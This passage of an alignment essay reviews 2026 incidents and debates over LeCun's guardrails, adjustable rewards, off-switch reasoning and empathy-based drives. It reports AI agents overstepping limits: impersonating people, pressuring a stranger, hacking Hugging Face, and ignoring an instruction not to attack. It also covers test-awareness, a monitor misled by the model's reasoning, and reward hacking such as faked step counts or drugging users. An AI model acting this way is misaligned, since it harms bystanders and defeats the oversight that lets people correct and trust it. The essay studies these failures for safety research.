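The right-hand column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might deliver one. The steep fall from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models may reflect progress, but the newer models were also much better at recognising that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall that explains. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

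### Did the agents do what they were asked?

LeCun told *Fortune* in an October interview that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to keep an agent's actions from reaching the outside world. His comments also covered a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a security test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

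The testers largely agree with him about the sandboxes. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out that the institute's researchers hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. The researchers were also not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Cyber Daily adds that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The institute had assumed that models with alignment training would not need explicit limits.

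It is harder to accept that the agents did exactly what people asked. Somebody asked Mythos 5 to find a flag, but nobody asked it to impersonate several people and pressure a stranger. A bad sandbox can explain how this conduct reached the stranger, but not why one model attacked in 60% of the simulated exercises and another in 1% of the same set. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Opus 4.7 is a borderline case by that definition, because its instructions set no limits on its targets, and it attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was clearly misaligned when it ignored an instruction not to attack.

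LeCun's reading is also awkward for his own architecture, because Byrnes worries about agents that carry out their objective by means nobody wanted. Here LeCun would contain the agent, which is sensible for a security test, but a household robot has to work among the people it might harm.

### Persistence at a task and the pursuit of power

None of these agents tried to take over anything. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents did not pursue goals beyond the exercise, coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Järviniemi and colleagues also think that Mythos 5's biased reasoning served the goal of completing its task, although they call their evidence for this indirect. Over-persistence best describes most of the conduct, meaning that an agent continues an assigned task by harmful means when it should give up or ask.

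Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed one phone number. That differs from the power-seeking that worries Byrnes and Russell, in which an agent would collect more money, access or copies of itself than its next step required, keep them after the task was over, or make itself hard to switch off.

But it went from seeking a flag to seeking an account, an email address, a phone number and finally money, which is the kind of reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. The incidents therefore support the claim that capable agents will pursue resources as a means to an unrelated goal. They offer little support for Thorstad's third claim, that agents will do so enough to disempower humanity. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and finding the flag would have ended the task. An objective that penalizes human pain has no such end, so it would be harder to tell whether an agent was being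 persistent or pursuing power.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes two ways instrumental behaviour can arise. It can follow from the goal that people give a system, because certain conditions are necessary for reaching that goal. It can also arise by chance, when training, user instructions and infrastructure combine in unexpected ways. An unsolvable exercise with an accidental internet connection looks like chance, but the pressure to solve it anyway looks more like a result of the goal.

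Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found mixed evidence for Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning makes language models more ruthless. The supporting evidence comes from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models they tested did. Specification gaming in training can apparently lead to much more serious misbehaviour.

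However, biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a wider range of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1. This fits the view of Byrnes's commenters that developers can keep training a model's character while they train its skills, at least for models that start from human text.

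The incidents are also relevant to LeCun's expectation that people will notice and correct bad behaviour. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous conduct after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

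## Can guardrails or human feedback repair a bad cost?

LeCun blames the incidents of 2026 on badly designed sandboxes, but his long-term remedy is a different kind of agent, which he calls "objective-driven AI". Such an agent plans how to do a task that people give it, and every plan must also satisfy guardrails that its designers have hard-wired. In 2019 he dismissed the idea that anyone would build a powerful machine without safeguards, and these guardrails are the safeguards he proposes. Other researchers would let users correct the objective through feedback, or would leave the agent uncertain about its objective.

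### LeCun's proposal

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun described the planner's cost as having two parts. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent applies the guardrails to every predicted state, not only the last one, so a delivery robot would not count a plan as good if the plan involved running someone over on the way. A long task, such as getting from New York to Paris, needs plans at several levels of detail, and the guardrails apply at each level. LeCun wants machines that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He used the phrase again in a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

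That August, Fortune (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, wanted developers to give AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had advocated for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He named two broad guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, and wanted many simple ones as well, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. In a debate with the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, he compared guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans. The Decoder reports that he expects machines to have a kind of morality one day, but thinks its content will depend on how people define the goals and guardrails.

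LeCun has kept this position since leaving Meta. His company, AMI Labs, lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems it is building. In February 2026 he rejected Bengio's suggestion that advanced AI should do without goals. He replied that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that an AI should be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals we give it, and that it "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints" (reply copied in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, a 2026 blog post). In April he added that an agent that can't predict the results of its actions might be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

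He was more cautious about the difficulty in Seoul on 12 October. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he conceded that building systems that check safety constraints before they act is not simple, though he considers it a problem that engineering can solve.

LeCun's design has advantages over fine-tuning. A cleverly worded prompt can get a language model to act against its training, but it can't change a cost term written in code. Mythos 5 attacked even though, when questioned separately, it could answer that its attack would harm a real person. In LeCun's agent, a prediction of harm to a stranger would automatically count against the plan, as long as a guardrail covered that kind of harm.

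### A penalty or a limit

LeCun's descriptions leave it unclear how strict a guardrail is. Let C(s) be the task cost of a state and G(s) the amount by which the state violates a guardrail, with 0 meaning no violation. A penalty adds the violation to the task cost:

$$\min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( C(s[t]) + \lambda\, G(s[t]) \big)$$

where λ is the weight of the guardrail. A hard limit removes every plan that breaks the rule, then picks the best of the rest:

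$$\min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]) \quad \text{subject to } G(s[t]) = 0 \text{ for every } t$$

The guardrails in the Harvard lecture act as penalties, since the agent minimises their costs together with the task cost. The word "must" in the reply to Bengio suggests that they are hard limits instead.

Suppose the household robot is carrying a knife to the sink, with a rule to keep the knife at least 1 metre from people. A child is standing near the direct route, and each second of delay adds 1 to the plan's cost. Driving past would bring the knife within 20 centimetres of the child for one predicted step, a violation of 0.8 metres.

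| Plan | Delay | Total with λ = 20 | Total with λ = 50 | With a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the child | 10 | 26 | 50 | Not allowed |
| Wait until the child leaves | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The robot drives past the child under the smaller penalty and waits under the larger one, but only for 50 seconds. A child who plays there for two minutes is therefore not safe, whereas a robot with a hard limit would wait for as long as the child stayed.

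Hard limits fail in a different way, by sometimes ruling out every plan. If the child runs to within a metre of the robot's knife, every available plan breaks the rule for at least one step. The designers need a fallback for such cases, such as holding the knife still and pointing it at the floor. Control engineers often replace the limit with a very large penalty. This works much like a limit when some plan satisfies the rule, and selects the plan with the smallest violation when none does.

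Predictions are also uncertain, so the designers must decide how much risk breaks the rule. LeCun's lecture allows planning for either the average or the worst case. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing 10 units of pain, it would pass a limit of 1 on the average, which is 0.1, but fail the same limit on the worst case, which is 10. But a strict worst-case limit might keep a robot out of the kitchen altogether, because it could drop a pan on someone's foot.

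### A guardrail on human pain

Neither formula helps if G measures the wrong thing. If the designers require that, from year 2, none of the 1,000 people with 10 units of pain per year may have more than 5, sedation passes because it leaves 0.1 units. The medicine leaves 10 units until the end of year 5 and 6 units after that, so the guardrail forbids the plan the designers wanted. If they raise the limit to 10, the medicine passes, but so does sedation. No limit on predicted pain can allow the medicine but forbid sedation or painless killing, because neither leaves people with more pain in any year than they would have while waiting for the medicine or taking it.

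The designers could instead forbid the agent from causing any pain. That would rule out surgery, vaccinations and pulling out a splinter, but still allow sedation with a painless gas.

A ban on treating anyone without consent would do much better. It allows surgery and excludes universal sedation, the drug drips and compulsory medicine, because it protects people's ability to refuse instead of limiting a quantity. Someone would still have to define consent for small children, unconscious patients and people whom the agent has misled. How much those gaps matter depends on the task. A robot clearing the table gains almost nothing by tricking someone into agreeing to an operation. A planner that minimises total pain could lower its cost by more than 300,000 units by getting round the rule, so its search would favour any gap it could find. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical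 alignment problem*, Byrnes similarly argues that restraining an agent with bad motives puts people in an adversarial relationship with ever more competent and creative machines, which he calls a bad plan.

LeCun's two broad guardrails are at least as hard to define. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientists directing them, and he says "we will still be their boss". A submission guardrail has to specify whose orders count, what to do when people disagree, and how far the agent may influence the orders it receives. If five of the 1,000 people give the orders, an agent could keep those five pleasantly drugged and obey whatever orders they give in that state. A cost based on everyone's pain would barely change. Clark calculates that, if a goal simply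 adds up welfare across a population, the penalty for controlling the overseers shrinks with their share of that population, which here is 0.5%.

### Narrow rules, refined like jet engines

Guardrails are most convincing when the designers can state them in physical terms. Suppose a robot's arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to detect a person and another 0.2 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. In that half second, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.4. If the robot is set to stop whenever someone comes within 1.2 metres, the arm will be still by the time they meet.

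This protection does not depend on the robot's goals or anyone's definition of pain. Engineers can test it with a dummy and widen the gap if the brakes are slower than expected. They can also put the rule in a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, so that it works even when the planner's world model is wrong. But a narrow rule covers only the behaviour it specifies. A robot that must keep its knife a metre away from people could satisfy the rule by locking the child out of the kitchen.

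LeCun expects people to find such gaps and close them. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He argues that engineers made cars and aircraft safe by "iterative refinement", and that getting AI slightly wrong may likewise hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". He doesn't claim that making AI safe will be easy. In Seoul he added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

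Gradual progress would help, because early mistakes would come from agents too weak to do great damage. But the comparison with jets assumes that faults show up in tests. Several recent language models, unlike a turbine blade, can tell when someone is testing them, and a planner that expects correction may have a reason to hide what it would do. LeCun also says the whole discussion is premature until there is a "semi credible design". That complaint was fairer before AMI Labs raised more than a billion dollars to develop his approach. It also counts against his own confidence that the approach is "safe by construction", as Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his claim, because if a design is too vague to criticise, nobody can yet show that it is safe.

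### Limits on impact and on unfamiliar plans

Some guardrails try to avoid listing harms one by one. An impact penalty, for example, counts against the agent any change from what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose the designers rate the impact of killing or sedating everyone at 100 and the medicine's at 20, and make each point count as much as 5,000 units of pain.

| Plan | Total pain | Impact | Pain plus penalty |
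|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Medicine | 320,000 | 20 | 420,000 |
| Sedation | 14,900 | 100 | 514,900 |
| Painless killing | 10,000 | 100 | 510,000 |

The agent makes the medicine. Any penalty between about 3,900 and 9,000 per point of impact would have worked, so the designers have some room for error. But if the medicine's impact were 60, no penalty would work, because one high enough to make killing score worse than the medicine would also make the medicine score worse than doing nothing. A drug that removes 40% of everyone's pain changes many lives, so someone has to decide which changes count, and that is close to the original problem.

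Designers could also reject plans that are unlike anything in the agent's experience. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov suggests an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much social drives and self-serving ones, such as gaining power or resources, usually contribute to the agent's plans. If a situation is new, or if self-serving drives dominate a plan to an unusual degree, the module makes the agent plan again. Universal sedation would presumably trigger it. An unprecedented medicine might too, but delaying it for human review would do little harm. Leventov admits that the module could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

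This kind of caution conflicts with how LeCun wants his agents to learn. He told Manyika that when an agent is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. Throwing toys is harmless, but an agent with access to a laboratory would need some limit on its experiments. DeepMind researchers have studied a stricter limit called MONA, which is meant to stop agents from carrying out long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks that both MONA and a goal that covers only the next hour are too limiting.

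### Rewards that users can adjust

An immutable cost keeps its designers' mistakes, so a natural alternative is one that people can correct while the agent is running. Silver and Sutton propose this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on quantities already present in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption, health measurements, and pain and pleasure.

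An agent that maximised just one of these would not be much use as a general assistant. Silver and Sutton would therefore have a neural network select and combine the signals to suit each request. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network. In the simplest version, which is roughly how Byrnes reads the proposal, the reward is a weighted sum of measured signals x:

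$$R_w(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \cdots + w_{100}\, x_{100}(s)$$

The agent maximises R, while a second learning process adjusts the weights w to make the user more satisfied. This could let a little human feedback direct a large amount of learning that needs no human involvement.

Silver explained the safety benefit in a podcast, using the example of an AI that paves over the world with paperclips. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being and it understood people's signals of distress, it would switch to a different combination of rewards as soon as the paperclips started to upset them. He did not claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would take "an enormous amount of research".

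The plan should work for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent is rewarded for a user's daily steps and raises them from 5,000 to 8,000 by nagging. The user's satisfaction falls from 7 to 4, so the weight on steps goes down and the nagging stops.

Byrnes objects that a more capable agent has other ways to score well. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. The user might see 30,000 steps in the app and rate their satisfaction 9, so the feedback would reinforce the fault. It could drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise forever under threat of death. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could copy itself and earn or steal money around the world, in case it needed to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. Adding distress signals to the reward gives the agent a reason to change them, if necessary by changing the people who produce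 them.

The adjustable weights are supposed to prevent this, but Byrnes replies that they only choose among the available combinations, which he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a sophisticated method of choosing doesn't help. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can also treat human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, with the measured signals serving only as a means to it. The agent would then gain directly from forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

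"All of them" is a strong claim, and Byrnes supports it with examples instead of a proof. He invites readers to propose a reward function and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. The examples are persuasive when the agent can deceive or overpower its user. With a less capable agent, feedback corrects the faults that users can see and dislike, which may be most of the faults in a household robot.

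Sutton has a more general answer to people who fear such agents. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he points out that these AIs "don't even exist yet" and asks whether the threat is a property of the machines or something we project onto them. Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton predict the abilities of future agents by reasoning about algorithms, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way. A reader of the essay was more hopeful, arguing that developers may have to solve reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case the tools for alignment would arrive along with the capabilities. Byrnes expected ordinary debugging to be enough to handle reward hacking in the language models of early 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, but the wide differences in how often today's agents cheat suggest that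 only some developers have come close to a fix.

Byrnes thinks some reward function and training environment would probably produce an agent that is both compassionate and superhumanly capable, and he is studying human social drives to try to find them.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Guardrails and feedback are both ways to improve the objective. A third approach, associated with Stuart Russell, is to make the agent take into account that its designers may have got the objective wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces this idea to a single decision.

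Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth 10 if the person it works for likes it and −20 if they hate it. The robot has the same objective as the person but doesn't know whether they will like the plan, and it gives a probability of 0.6 that they will. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and leave the off switch within their reach. The person knows whether they like the plan and will stop the robot if they don't.

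| Robot's choice | Person likes the plan (60%) | Person hates it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, and it needs no guardrail to make it do so. If U is the plan's unknown value to the person, the general result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

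An informed person picks the better option in each case on the left side, while the robot has to pick one option for both cases on the right. The left side can't be smaller, and it is larger whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good.

LeCun's agent is not uncertain about its objective, because its intrinsic cost function defines which plans are good. Suppose the agent is certain that a plan would lower its cost by 10, but there is a 40% chance that people would stop it if asked. If it lets them decide, the expected reduction is 6, which is 4 less than if it goes ahead without asking. An objection would be evidence about what people want, but the agent's objective is to minimise its intrinsic cost, not to satisfy their wishes.

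An agent with a fixed cost still has a reason to listen to people who may know something about the medicine that it doesn't. But that reason doesn't apply to someone who fully understands the medicine and simply doesn't want it.

Designers could replace the fixed cost with an estimate of what people want and let the agent learn from what they say and do. The fixed part would then be the rule for learning from people rather than a list of drives. The usual objection is that the agent has less reason to defer to people as it learns. The table below shows the same plan as the robot becomes more confident that the person will like it. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

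| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Go ahead | Let an infallible person decide | Let a fallible person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the person never makes mistakes, deferring never does worse, but it gains only 0.2 when the robot is 99% confident, so even a small delay would make the robot stop asking. If the person can make mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring the switch once its confidence passes about 97%.

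That does no harm if the robot has learned the right objective, since it would overrule only mistakes. The danger is that it becomes confident in a wrong one. Suppose the designers let it consider only two possibilities, that people want less pain, or that they want less pain and more pleasure. Neither includes the freedom to live a normal life. When people object to the drug drips, both possibilities imply that they should be pleased, so the robot can explain the objections only as human error. The more they protest, the less reliable it judges them to be, and the less reason it has to let them decide. Uncertainty protects people only if the possibilities the agent considers include something close to what they want.

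Clark mentions a shutdown proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't rely on the agent learning what people want. Thornley would give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it can have no preference between being shut down now and later, even if it would get more done in the extra time. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to keep running. LeCun's planner can't have such preferences as long as it gives every plan a single total cost, because any two totals are either equal or one is lower.

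## Does human empathy show that a cost on others' pain can work?

Most people find other people's pain unpleasant, and hardly any of them respond by sedating those in pain. A mind can therefore have the drive that LeCun suggests and still be safe to live with. Byrnes, who criticises LeCun for not specifying the cost, bases his own research on this fact. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

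But LeCun's proposal copies only one part of a kind person's mind, the dislike of others' pain. Someone who dislikes a neighbour's pain also wants the neighbour's good opinion, gets tired, and lacks the power to sedate a city. Before we build that dislike into a machine, we need to know which of these other motives and limits make it safe in people.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks the main safeguard is a second social drive, "Approval Reward." The first, "Sympathy Reward," makes people share a friend's pleasure or displeasure. Approval Reward is the special case of this response where the friend is thinking about them. It makes people want their friends, and anyone they admire, to like them and give them credit instead of blame.

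In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes acknowledges that sympathy by itself gives us some motive to put unhappy people into machines that simulate a pleasant life, slip antidepressants into their drinks, or give them lobotomies, as doctors once did. He thinks most of us don't want to do these things because Approval Reward creates an opposing motive that is usually stronger.

Approval can restrain people even in private, because imagining someone's reaction also produces the reward. A man who imagines his friend finding out about the drugged drink immediately feels some of the shame. Byrnes argues that this grows into pride in being a certain kind of person. A plan can then feel wrong because of what it involves doing, no matter how good its results are.

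Ordinary rewards don't have this effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button after noticing a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, with a ruthless streak underneath. He thinks Approval Reward works differently because a person's reward function can in effect take that person's thoughts as input. LeCun's cost module scores predicted states of the world, so it adds no cost merely because the agent plans to drug someone. To build in Approval Reward, designers would have to let the module score the agent's reasons and intentions too.

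Approval also changes how people plan. Byrnes thinks someone saving for a car usually feels proud straight away, rather than just accepting displeasure now for a reward in three months. If he is right, most human plans need some approval at every step, at least in the planner's imagination. That would rule out many schemes that are rewarding only at the end. LeCun's agent would carry out such a scheme whenever the scheme had the lowest total cost.

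Byrnes thinks language models imitate some of this behaviour, but he expects reinforcement learning agents and planners to lack the drive unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### One total or many competing values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers an explanation of human moderation that needs no special drive for approval. Evolution gave animals many "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Hunger, fear, attachment and social norms are also selectors, each acting in its own circumstances. Heylighen denies that the brain adds them up into one score or keeps them in a separate module. When one selector favours an extreme action, others tend to counteract it.

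LeCun's agent has both the separate module and the single score. If Heylighen is right about humans, our empathy is poor evidence that such an agent would be safe, because people never rank every possible plan by sympathy. Byrnes would disagree about the anatomy, since he thinks the innate drives are located together in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But both accounts imply that sympathy is safe in people because it operates alongside other motives.

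Heylighen also makes the bolder claim that a single overriding goal could not govern any intelligent agent in the real world. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than any computer could examine, and life offers far more possibilities. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs many values to pick out what is relevant.

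This argument would also rule out strong chess programs, which have one goal and can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They beat every human player by searching the promising moves and estimating the rest, and LeCun's critic does the same kind of estimating. An agent also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that its off switch is one.

The argument applies better to language models, since they absorb the values of the many people whose text they learn from. But Heylighen is too confident when he puts the chance that a language model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory at zero. Models may well never propose that particular idea, but in the security tests of 2026, a model harmed strangers to finish an assigned task.

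### Looking away

Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and we can end the unpleasantness by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail. We may pay no attention to the sufferers, fail to see them as people, regard them as enemies, think them unimportant, or believe that they are doing fine. All of these can happen by accident, but Byrnes points out that sympathy itself gives us a reason to bring them about. He is puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is again that we want approval, and people admire compassion. He also mentions love, and the anxiety that pulls our attention back.

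In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. The researchers told some of them that Elaine was very like them, to increase their empathy, and told the others that she was not. Some of the women could leave after the first two rounds, while the rest expected to watch to the end.

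| What the women heard about Elaine | Offered to take her place, if they could leave | Offered, if they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| She was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| She was like them | 91% | 82% |

Each group had only eleven women, so the percentages are rough. Still, the women in the top row mostly helped when they couldn't leave, as we would expect of an agent that minimises its own distress. Those in the bottom row behaved more as if they cared what happened to Elaine after they left. Psychologists have argued since about whether guilt or some other selfish motive could explain the difference. Even so, the top row should worry AI designers, because an AI with a cost on perceived pain could behave helpfully in every test that gave it no way to avoid perceiving the pain.

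Most experiments with artificial agents have not included a cost on others' pain. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, used agents that learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The "empathic" agent also estimated how good another agent's position would be by its own standards, and gave that estimate some weight in its decisions. In two small grid worlds, it did less harm to the other agents than a purely self-interested learner. Its method has the same weakness as the golden rule. Because the agent judges others' positions by its own standards, one that would be content under sedation has no reason to avoid sedating others.

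In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man gave each agent an internal state, such as its energy, that it had to keep close to a healthy level. Some agents could observe how their partner was doing. For others, the researchers linked the partners' internal states, so that one agent's distress directly made the other worse off. In all three simple environments they tried, agents helped their partners only when this link was present. The household robot that drove past the trapped hand was like the unlinked agents, because it could predict the pain but had no cost attached to it.

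A cost on another's distress can lead an agent to help when knowing about the distress does not. But the agents in these simulations had no way to numb their partners or cut the link between them. Suppose an agent loses 2 units by passing food to a partner and gains 5 from relieving their shared distress, while blocking the partner's signal loses it 1 unit and brings the same relief. The agent comes out ahead by 3 if it helps and by 4 if it blocks the signal, so it blocks the signal.

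Some newer work draws on empathy without using a cost on distress. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. In one test, they asked a model which room it would recommend to a burglar looking for something valuable. After this training, deceptive answers from Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. That is a large effect on honesty, but misleading a burglar isn't obviously unkind, and the result doesn't show whether the model would help anyone in pain.

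### How a brain might recognise someone else's pain

If evolution solved the problem of attaching a drive to other people's feelings, its solution might be worth copying. The problem is much like the one with the frozen pain scorer. A brain learns its concepts during its lifetime, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of neurons will represent "my friend is in pain".

Byrnes proposes a way around this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". Other circuits learn to switch on the same signal when the person is only in our thoughts, much as people can shudder when told that a spider is behind them.

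For a fraction of a second, the "thinking of a person" signal turns attention away from the brain's own bodily sensations, so any activity related to feelings at that moment should reflect how the other person seems to feel. A circuit that has learned from the brain's own pleasure and displeasure then detects, say, displeasure in that activity. Because the signal is on, the brain attributes the displeasure to the other person. The resulting feeling is unpleasant if that person counts as a friend and pleasant if they count as an enemy, and it is stronger when the encounter seems important.

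The same circuit would produce the desire for approval. Eye contact or a friend saying hello activates it strongly, usually when the other person is thinking about us, so we learn to want them to feel good about us in particular.

Unlike a frozen scorer, the circuit keeps learning from the brain's own feelings, so it can adjust when the brain's concepts change without anyone supplying new labels. A machine without comparable feelings would lack that source of labels. Byrnes leans towards having programmers search the machine's learned concepts for human emotions and label them by hand, but he acknowledges that this brings back a dilemma. If the labels keep updating, the machine may eventually learn from situations where they no longer mean what the programmers intended, but if the updates stop, the labels go out of date, as they did for the frozen scorer.

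All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictions, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy neurons are, and can only guess where the "thinking of a person" signal is. Studies of rats offer some support. Rats will choose a path through a maze that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that a rat might do this just because it likes the sound of a happy squeak.

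The theory is also hard to falsify. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, we might expect people with a lot of one to have a lot of the other. Byrnes has the impression that they often don't. He explains this by differences in how often each kind of situation triggers the circuit in a given person, which is plausible but could explain almost any pattern. He does derive one prediction, that people who are hard to excite will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he says he hasn't checked it.

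Beren Millidge's rival theory, set out in a 2023 essay, is that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that learns what is good or bad for itself naturally applies those lessons to others in similar situations. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. If seeing someone else's burnt hand never hurts, a brain should learn that the sight is harmless to the observer. On Millidge's view, an agent like LeCun's might acquire some empathy without anyone designing it, while on Byrnes's view it would soon unlearn any empathy it had.

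### Would the balance hold in a machine?

Even a perfect copy of both drives might fail in a machine, and Byrnes has spent months on three ways it could. One is that the machine might misjudge who counts as a fellow being. People differ over whether flies or bees matter, and a blog post or a friend's opinion can change their minds. A machine might end up as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and speech, and rely on people's desire to see animals treated well to protect animals. This is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because animals would be protected only as far as people want them to be.

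Another worry is that the social drives that restrain people might not restrain a far more powerful AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates himself as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people behave well because someone might catch them. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. On this view, a superintelligent machine could devise lies that no one would ever discover, so nothing would restrain it. If it craved admiration, it could brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

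The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he is honest more out of pride than fear. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee is only one leader, and he still had to deal with voters, colleagues and other countries, so his example is weak evidence about a machine that nobody can restrain. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the drives are set up correctly.

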